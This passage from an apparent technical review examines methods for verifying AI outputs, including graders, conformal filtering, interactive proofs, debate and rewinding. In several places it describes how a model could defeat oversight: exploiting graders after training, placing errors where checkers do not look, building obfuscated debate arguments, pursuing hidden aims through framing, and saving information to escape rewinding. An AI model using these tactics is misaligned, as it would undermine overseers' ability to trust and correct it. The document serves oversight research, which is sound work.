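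A more elaborate check can raise precision, but its value also depends on the task. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defends its answer as a list of checkable claims while another challenges the weakest ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended and Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged, Haiku accepted an unchanged answer on 77% of GPQA-Diamond questions. Of those answers, 84.2% were correct, about 30 percentage points more than on the remaining questions. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, some weaker pairs of models lost this advantage entirely, and sometimes rejected answers were more likely to be correct than accepted ones.

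### Drawing attempts until one passes

If a grader rejects an output, a developer can have the model try again until something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how well this works. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of submitting a correct output within *N* attempts is

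$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in parentheses is the chance that the grader accepts anything, and *a*/*s* is its precision. With the 5% success rate and the error rates above, *a* is 0.0465 and *s* is 0.1415:

| Attempts allowed | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance of submitting a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 30 | 79% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 33% |

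Retrying greatly raises the rate of correct submissions at first, but can never raise it above the grader's precision. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls the difference between precision and the model's own success rate the "verifier gain", which is 28 percentage points here. With a hundred attempts, the model almost always produces at least one correct output, but the system still submits a wrong one two times in three.

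Retrying can also lower the success rate if the number of attempts is limited. Iyengar analyzed a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, using a language model's grades of its patches. With only one attempt per issue, submitting only the patches the grader accepted at a standard threshold lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the grader rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again.

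Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the number of attempts carries information too. If the grader rejected many attempts before accepting one, the task is probably hard for the model, and the accepted output is more likely to be a false positive. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had people check accepted answers to math problems, grouped by how many attempts it took to get one:

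| Attempts needed | Accepted answers that people judged wrong | The same answers, as judged by two model graders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 7% and 12% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 10% and 18% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 13% and 24% |

GRPO training pushes the model hardest toward the accepted outputs that are most likely to be wrong. In a group of eight attempts, it gives a lone accepted attempt an advantage of about +2.65, but gives each accepted attempt only +1 when half the group is accepted.

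Asking for more verdicts on each output helps only if the graders make different mistakes. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a model grader chosen at random from a pool of eight. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight graders. The majority accepted 95.5% of correct answers, compared with 93.1% for a single verdict, but also 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7%, so it brought almost no benefit. On GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and with 64 attempts per question the success rate rose by 4.8 points.

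### When every check comes back clean

Suppose experts carefully check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *f*, the chance of 300 clean checks in a row is (1 − *f*)<sup>300</sup>. This drops to 5% when

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

so developers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In the terms of the PAC definition, *ε* is 0.01 and *δ* is 0.05. For *n* clean checks, the bound is approximately 3/*n*. A single failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

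This calculation assumes that the checks catch every failure. If the experts notice only half of the failures, 300 clean checks put the failure rate below about 2%. The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent, because 300 checks on near-copies of one task give little information about other tasks.

A bound of 1% may be fine for formatting mistakes but not for failures that could destroy a database or injure someone. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, 300 checks would miss it 97% of the time, yet it would occur about 100 times in a million tasks. Rabanser and colleagues cite targets that other industries set for severe failures. The strictest level of one industrial safety standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by checks alone that a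 model meets the first target would take about 300,000 checks with no failures. At four hours per check, one expert would need 1.2 million hours, or roughly 600 years of full-time work.

An automatic grader can score that many outputs, but its own errors hide such rare events. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs and catches 70% of failures, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 raises its rejection rate from 5% to 5.00065%. To detect this difference, developers would have to know how often the grader rejects correct outputs far more precisely than any realistic labeled sample allows. People could instead review every output the grader rejects, but that is about 5% of all outputs, and they would still miss the failures it accepts.

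### Conformal methods

Conformal methods instead remove the doubtful parts of an output until what remains is probably free of errors. A language model splits an answer into claims, and a scoring program rates how well the evidence supports each one. The system then deletes every claim that scores below a cutoff. The main question is how high to set the cutoff.

Suppose an answer about the factory's delays makes four claims:

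| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine B lost the most time | 0.9 | Yes |
| Machine B had a worn bearing | 0.7 | Yes |
| The operators skipped an inspection | 0.6 | No |
| Machine A lost 30 minutes | 0.4 | Yes |

The cutoff must be just above 0.6 to remove the false claim, but that cutoff also removes the true claim about machine A. Developers find the required cutoff this way for each answer in a labeled sample. With 19 labeled answers and a target of 90%, they sort the 19 cutoffs and use the 18th lowest for all future answers.

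If a new answer comes from the same source as the labeled ones, its own required cutoff is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks in the combined list. The chosen cutoff is too low only if the new answer's required cutoff ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of at most 10%. This guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, but the system then has to delete more.

It can delete nearly everything. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on answers that draw on several rounds of document searches. They used two older, small models on three sets of questions, with a target of 95%:

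| Measure | Range over the six combinations |
|---|---|
| Answers with every claim supported, before filtering | 56–76% |
| Answers with every remaining claim supported, after filtering | 96–97% |
| Claims that survived | 4–31% |
| Answers with anything left | 10–51% |

The method met its target, but an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claims. In the worst case, only 10% of the answers had any content left, and 72% of those were fully supported. A less strict target can be more useful because it leaves more content. With a target of 80%, most answers in every combination kept at least one claim.

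The experiment was small, with 60 questions per set, and the models that wrote the answers also labeled the claims. The small sample made the filter especially strict. With 30 labeled answers, a 95% target requires the highest cutoff that any of them needed, so one false claim with a high score can determine the cutoff for everything else. More labels would reduce this problem, but a better scoring method would probably help more.

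The guarantee is also only an average over all questions. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026), a single cutoff for long answers about inventions and landmarks met the target overall, but it was stricter than necessary for inventions and fell short of the target for landmarks. Adjusting the cutoff to each question brought both closer to the target. Even then, filtering can only delete claims, so it can't add the real cause of the delays to a factory report that never mentions it.

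### After training against the grader

All these methods require new outputs to resemble the labeled ones, although they differ in what has to stay the same:

| Method | What must stay the same |
|---|---|
| Corrected success rate and certification test | The grader's sensitivity and specificity |
| Precision of accepted outputs | Those two rates and the model's success rate |
| Bound from clean checks | The model's failure rate |
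| Conformal filtering | How high a cutoff the answers need |

Reinforcement learning can change every one of these, including the grader's specificity. Suppose a model starts with a success rate of 40%, and the grader has the sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.70 from the first example. The pass rate is 56%. After training, it is 80%. Using the old error rates, the developers calculate that the success rate has risen from 40% to 77%. But if the specificity has fallen to 0.30, the formula gives

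$$\theta = \frac{0.80 + 0.30 - 1}{0.95 + 0.30 - 1} = 0.40$$

and the model hasn't improved at all. The pass rate alone cannot distinguish these cases. Nor can the confidence interval, which covers only the chance variation in the old labels.

Specificity can fall substantially even when no model has been trained against the grader. Iyengar examined 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by comparing its original tests with a more thorough set. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

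Conformal filters have the same weakness. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the cutoff using claims by GPT-4 and then filtered answers by other models. The share of answers free of false claims sometimes fell below the target, especially in mathematics. When they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, reliability dropped sharply. A model rewarded by the scoring program might learn to produce similar false claims. Adding enough such claims to the labeled data restored reliability but left many more answers empty.

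The simplest solution is to stop training, draw new outputs from the finished model and have people label them. The methods then apply to that model, on tasks like the ones in the sample. But developers shouldn't use the same labels to choose among many versions. If they test 20 versions that are all exactly at the failure limit, and each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly certifying a version, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. New labels also don't help if the model has learned to produce errors that the labelers miss.

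Another option is to limit how far training can move the model. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model known to be safe and a second version optimized for performance. It uses labeled outputs from the safe model to set a limit on how much more likely any output can be than under the safe model. The system then randomly rejects some of the optimized model's outputs to stay within that limit. This can work because if no output becomes more than five times as likely, failures cannot become more than five times as common. A failure rate of 1% could then rise to at most 5%.

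This is one of the few guarantees that can still hold under optimization, and Prinster and colleagues found that it worked in tasks such as designing biological molecules. It is less promising for long text because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Making each of 1,000 tokens just 1% more likely makes the whole text about 21,000 times as likely, so a limit of five would allow almost no change. The method also needs a safe model to start from, so it can't start from one that fails 95% of the time on a hard task.

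The steps within an attempt at a long task are not independent samples. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's earlier decisions change the situations it meets later, so accurate confidence estimates for single steps do not guarantee an accurate estimate for the whole attempt. Developers can avoid this problem by labeling each complete attempt as one item. But if an expert needs a full day to check one attempt, the 200 labels in the first example would take most of a working year.

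## Bounding error by checking part of a long output

An expert who doesn't have time to check a whole output can check part of it. Checking random parts can show that errors are not widespread, but it usually misses a single serious error. Other methods can catch isolated errors by making a model answer questions about its work, but only under conditions that many open-ended tasks do not meet.

### Random spot checks

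Suppose a research report makes 1,000 claims and 5% of them are false. An expert picks claims at random and judges each one correctly. If a share *ε* of the claims is false, the chance that *t* checks miss every false claim is about

$$(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

With *ε* = 0.05 and *t* = 59, the probability that the expert finds no false claims is 0.048, so the expert finds at least one about 95% of the time. If all 59 checks are clean, the expert can be 95% confident that the share of false claims is below about 5%, as with clean checks on whole outputs.

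Now suppose that only one of the 1,000 claims is false, but it names the wrong cause and makes the whole report harmful. The same 59 checks would find it about 6% of the time, so a reward based on them would give the harmful report full marks about 94% of the time. To find the false claim 95% of the time, the expert would have to check 950 claims. A small random sample can therefore bound the overall error rate, but it will probably miss an isolated error.

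Choosing which part to check at random still matters. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organizer who checks a conference schedule against one of its *J* requirements, picked at random. If the schedule contains a conflict, the organizer finds one with probability at least 1/*J*. With 500 requirements this may be only 0.2%, but the bound holds however the model arranged the schedule. It would not hold if the organizer always checked the first page, because a model could learn to make its errors elsewhere.

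### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker checker that a claim is true. Here the prover is an AI model, and the checker is a person or a simple program. The checker asks questions, usually chosen partly at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. A good interactive proof has two properties:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the checker with high probability.
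- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, the checker accepts it with only a small probability, whatever the prover does.

Soundness is a much stronger guarantee than a low measured false positive rate, which describes one model's outputs at one time. Soundness covers every possible strategy, so training a model against the checker cannot break the guarantee as long as its assumptions hold.

A well-chosen random question can catch even an isolated error. One example that Zhang and colleagues mention is Freivalds' check of a matrix product. Suppose a model multiplies two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and claims that the product is *C*. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about a billion steps. The checker instead picks a random column *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones and tests whether

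$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes about 3 million steps. If one entry of *C* is wrong, the test catches the error whenever *r* has a 1 in the matching position, which happens half the time. Checking one entry at random would find it one time in a million.

If one run of a check accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, then *R* runs with fresh random questions all accept it with probability at most (1/3)<sup>*R*</sup>. Ten runs reduce this bound to 1 in 59,049, and 26 runs reduce it to about 1 in 2.5 trillion. An honest prover that always passes one run also passes all of them. A very low error is useful in training, where a model may make millions of attempts.

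Self-proving models, which Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced, apply this idea directly. Developers train such a model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed checker. For example, a model asked for the largest number that divides both 252 and 198 might output 18, along with the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The checker confirms the equation and that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no larger common divisor exists. According to Zhang and colleagues, soundness has to hold against every prover, but the model only has to prove its answers on average over the inputs. A user can therefore trust an answer that passes, although the model may fail to prove some correct answers.

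These guarantees do not hold when two ordinary language models play prover and checker, as in the tests by Sedoc and colleagues, because the checker can accept a bad argument. When GPT-5.4 defended its GPQA Diamond answers against a smaller model, the smaller model accepted only 43% of them unchanged, and 2.4% of those were wrong.

### Computations that ask a judge

A 1992 theorem shows that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that such classical results need an exact mathematical definition of the computation, which nobody can write for an expert's judgment.

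Researchers therefore model the expert as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. The task becomes a written procedure that sometimes queries the oracle. For example, a procedure could ask an engineer whether each of 10,000 recorded factory delays was mechanical, then report whether more than half were. The aim is to check the result while asking the engineer far fewer than 10,000 questions.

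### Debate between two models

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, adds a second model that argues against the first. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one model writing a large software change and another reviewing it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company runs. A person can look that up without reading the rest of the change.

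Debate can therefore find an isolated error, because the opponent points to it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the checker has to read. One model writes out the result of every step of a computation, and the other either accepts it or points to one faulty step. If the computation has *s* simple steps, the checker reads at most

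$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a million steps this is about 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed step and 3 give its result and its two inputs.

This works only if one side argues for the truth and can find the other's error. Chen and colleagues question whether developers can rely on that. The two models need similar abilities and the right incentives, and two copies of one model may miss the same errors.

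An honest and capable debater can still fail against an obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones. Both sides may know the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it. If the flaw is in one of 100 steps and the honest debater has to guess, they have a 1% chance of picking the right one. This problem arose unplanned in early experiments.

One remedy, from 2024, requires the first model to write out its full argument in advance, including an answer to every plausible objection. This argument can be extremely long. In prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025), the prover breaks its claim into smaller ones and an opponent assigns each a probability. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If neither side can find a flaw, the prover loses, so it gains nothing by obfuscating. However, the method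 also rejects true claims whose only arguments depend on small changes in the probabilities.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let the opponent sample at random instead of searching for the flaw. Suppose a model says that most of the 99 papers on a question support its claim:

- If it says that 66 papers support the claim, a false claim requires at least 17 false entries among those 66, because at most 49 papers really support it. One random check finds a false entry about a quarter of the time.
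- If it says that 50 papers support the claim, a single false entry is enough to change the result. One random check may find it only 2% of the time.

The opponent may object that the second argument is too sensitive, and the model then loses the debate even if its claim is true. Li and colleagues justify this rule by saying that an argument built on fuzzy human judgments should not depend on any one of them.

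The smaller claims may also need breaking down. If a random choice at each level finds a false subclaim at least one time in *ρ*, one run through *d* levels exposes a false claim with probability at least *ρ*<sup>−*d*</sup>. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, this bound is 1/64, so about 190 runs would expose a false claim 95% of the time. Each run ends with one question to the judge, so this takes about 190 questions, while checking every claim at the lowest level would take 99<sup>3</sup>, or about 970,000. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better on such an argument if it can learn the judge's answers only by asking.

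### One model and a robust computation

Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that, without an honest opponent, no efficient method can check every computation that uses a judge. If the result depends on every answer the judge gives, the checker has to confirm each one. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the problem to robust computations.

A computation is *ε*-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a share *ε* of the judge's answers change. In the factory example, suppose the engineer would classify 6,000 of the 10,000 delays as mechanical. At least 1,000 answers would have to change before "more than half" became false, so the computation is robust to changes in just under 10% of them. If the engineer would classify only 5,001 delays as mechanical, one changed answer would be enough to make the claim false.

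Robustness helps because many answers must then be wrong for the result to be false. A list would need at least 1,000 wrong answers to support the false result that at most half the delays were mechanical. By the spot-check formula, 29 random checks would find at least one of them about 95% of the time.

But the list has to be fixed before the checker chooses what to inspect. Otherwise, the model can give correct answers for the records the checker asks about and wrong ones for the rest. In one of their methods, Chen and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic fingerprint:

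1. The model runs the procedure, records every question and answer, and sends the checker a short fingerprint of the record. It cannot feasibly find a different record with the same fingerprint.
2. It proves by a standard cryptographic method that the record leads to the claimed result.
3. The checker picks 2/*ε* entries at random, and the model reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint.
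4. The judge answers the same questions, and the checker rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If more than a share *ε* of the recorded answers are wrong, the random checks miss all of them at most 14% of the time. Chen and colleagues state a total error of at most 1/2 after allowing for failures in the cryptography, and repetition can reduce it. This method is sound only against models with limited computing power. Another version uses checksums and is sound even against models with unlimited computing power, but it requires more work from the checker.

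### Rewinding the model

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, replace the fingerprint with rewinding, which developers can do to a model but not to a person. They save the model's state just after it has fixed its record, ask for one entry, and restore the saved state before asking for another. The model has no memory of the earlier question, so it cannot adjust its next answer to fit. Each possible question has one fixed answer, as if the model had handed over the whole record.

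For an *ε*-robust computation, the method has these guarantees:

- An honest model always convinces the checker of a correct result.
- A dishonest model convinces it of a wrong result with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power.
- The checker asks the judge on the order of 1/*ε* questions, however long the computation is.

The checker must also process the written procedure once in advance, but it can reuse that work for later inputs. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the developers do not rewind. An agent that can write to a file or send a message could save information about earlier questions, so developers would have to restore its whole environment or block it from writing files or sending messages.

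Guan and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to measure how many judge queries the checker needs. Their judge was a small program that guesses a digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the judge on many random sets of six pixels from one image and output whether most of the guesses matched a proposed digit. Across computations with 2<sup>8</sup> to 2<sup>26</sup> (about 67 million) judge queries, the checker needed a median of about 76 queries.

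The number of checks stayed nearly constant because it depends on robustness rather than length. The result could change only if at least about 31% of the judge's answers changed. The probability that 77 random checks would all miss that many errors is 0.69<sup>77</sup>, less than one in 2 trillion. The protocol's total error was below one in a trillion. On the largest computations, the checker took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long as the direct run.

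The experiment shows that the method runs and that the checker's workload grows slowly. It does not show that real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues selected images for which the computation was robust. They also note that a checker could have estimated these simple majorities without a prover by sampling about as many judge answers. The same is true of the factory example. The method becomes necessary when a procedure processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions.

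*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a third approach, which needs neither an honest opponent nor robustness. The judge digitally signs each answer, and the model then proves that the result follows from validly signed answers. This saves the checker's time but not the judge's, because the engineer would still have to answer and sign all 10,000 questions. Users also have to trust the signer.

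### Do long tasks have a written procedure?

These methods check whether a model carried out a procedure correctly, so someone has to write the procedure first. No such procedure exists for a task like "find out why this factory is behind schedule". Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify tasks that people cannot describe as a procedure.

Even a detailed procedure may leave out requirements that experts take for granted. In an example from Li and colleagues, the instructions for a social science project may not forbid calculating hundreds of statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. The model also chooses which true claims to present and how to frame them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use this kind of freedom to pursue another aim without much reducing its chance of winning. A correct verdict on one claim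 therefore does not show that the whole report is balanced.

Developers could define the procedure as asking 1,000 experts whether the report is good and taking the majority view. The result is robust unless opinion is closely divided. But each expert would have to read the whole report, so polling a few dozen experts directly would take no more work.

### Does the result survive a few wrong judgments?

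Chen and colleagues motivate their work with a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. The most natural procedure approves the contract only if the judge approves every passage. This task is not robust under that procedure, because one changed answer turns approval into rejection.

They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces random mistakes by the judges, but it does not solve the problem with the contract. Suppose five people judge each of 200 passages, for 1,000 judgments. Changing three judgments on one passage can still change the result. The checker would need about 630 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, whereas one person could judge every passage once with 200 judgments.

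The same difficulty arises whenever one fact can decide the result:

| Task | Is there a written procedure? | Does the result survive a few wrong judgments? |
|---|---|---|
| Classify 10,000 delays and report the most common type | Yes | Yes, if one type is clearly ahead |
| Report whether most studies support a claim | Yes, once someone decides which studies count | Yes at 66 of 99, but not at 50 of 99 |
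| Confirm that a contract has no harmful clause | Yes, if a judge can assess each clause | No |
| Confirm that an agent made no forbidden payment in 5,000 cases | Yes, if the rules are clear | No |
| Change a large program without breaking it | Only in part | Usually not, since one bug can break it |
| Find out why a factory is behind schedule | No | The question has no precise meaning without a procedure |

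A debate could still find the one bad item in the contract or the payments if the opponent knows where it is. If a program can recognize bad items, it can check every item.

### Are the judge's answers right?

The guarantees of Chen and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues assume that the judge's answers are correct, but real judges make mistakes. If the engineer overlooks half of the wrong answers at random, the factory example needs 59 checks instead of 29. But if training has taught the model to make only errors that the engineer overlooks, no number of checks will find them.

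The theory also lets an honest model ask the judge every question in the procedure. If the judge is a person, the model would have to predict most of the answers instead. If its predictions matched the engineer's answers 97% of the time, all 29 checks would agree only about 41% of the time, so the checker would reject most true results. Accepting up to 7 mismatches in 130 checks would bring the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections each below 5%, but it would take more than four times as many checks.

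Zhang and colleagues prove more general bounds that allow for mistakes by the human checker. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. The bounds require known limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the checker makes a mistake. For open-ended work, developers would have to estimate both, and the estimates could become wrong as the model changes.

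A judge may also give different answers to the same question. Holland and colleagues set out an earlier debate method for this case, in which the checker settles a dispute by asking the judge the same question repeatedly. With that method's constants, this takes tens of millions of answers, even when a small shift in the judge's probabilities changes the result by no more than the same amount. A practical version could probably use far fewer, but even thousands of answers from a human judge are expensive.

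Wrong verdicts can do more harm when a model learns from them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study models that must learn an unknown standard from a judge's verdicts on their debates. For any fixed number *d* above 1, they construct a problem that takes at most *d* mistakes to learn if every verdict is right. With *k* wrong verdicts, any learner can be forced to make on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes. In ordinary online learning, the learner is shown the correct answer after each attempt. If *k* of those answers are wrong and *k* is large, a learner can still limit the extra mistakes to slightly more than *k*. These are worst-case results, so they do not predict how real models would learn from debate.

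For the factory report, these methods could plausibly support a claim about what share of delays were mechanical, if the margin is wide and engineers rarely disagree about the records. But the claim that a worn bearing caused those delays may depend on a single inspection record, which someone still has to read.
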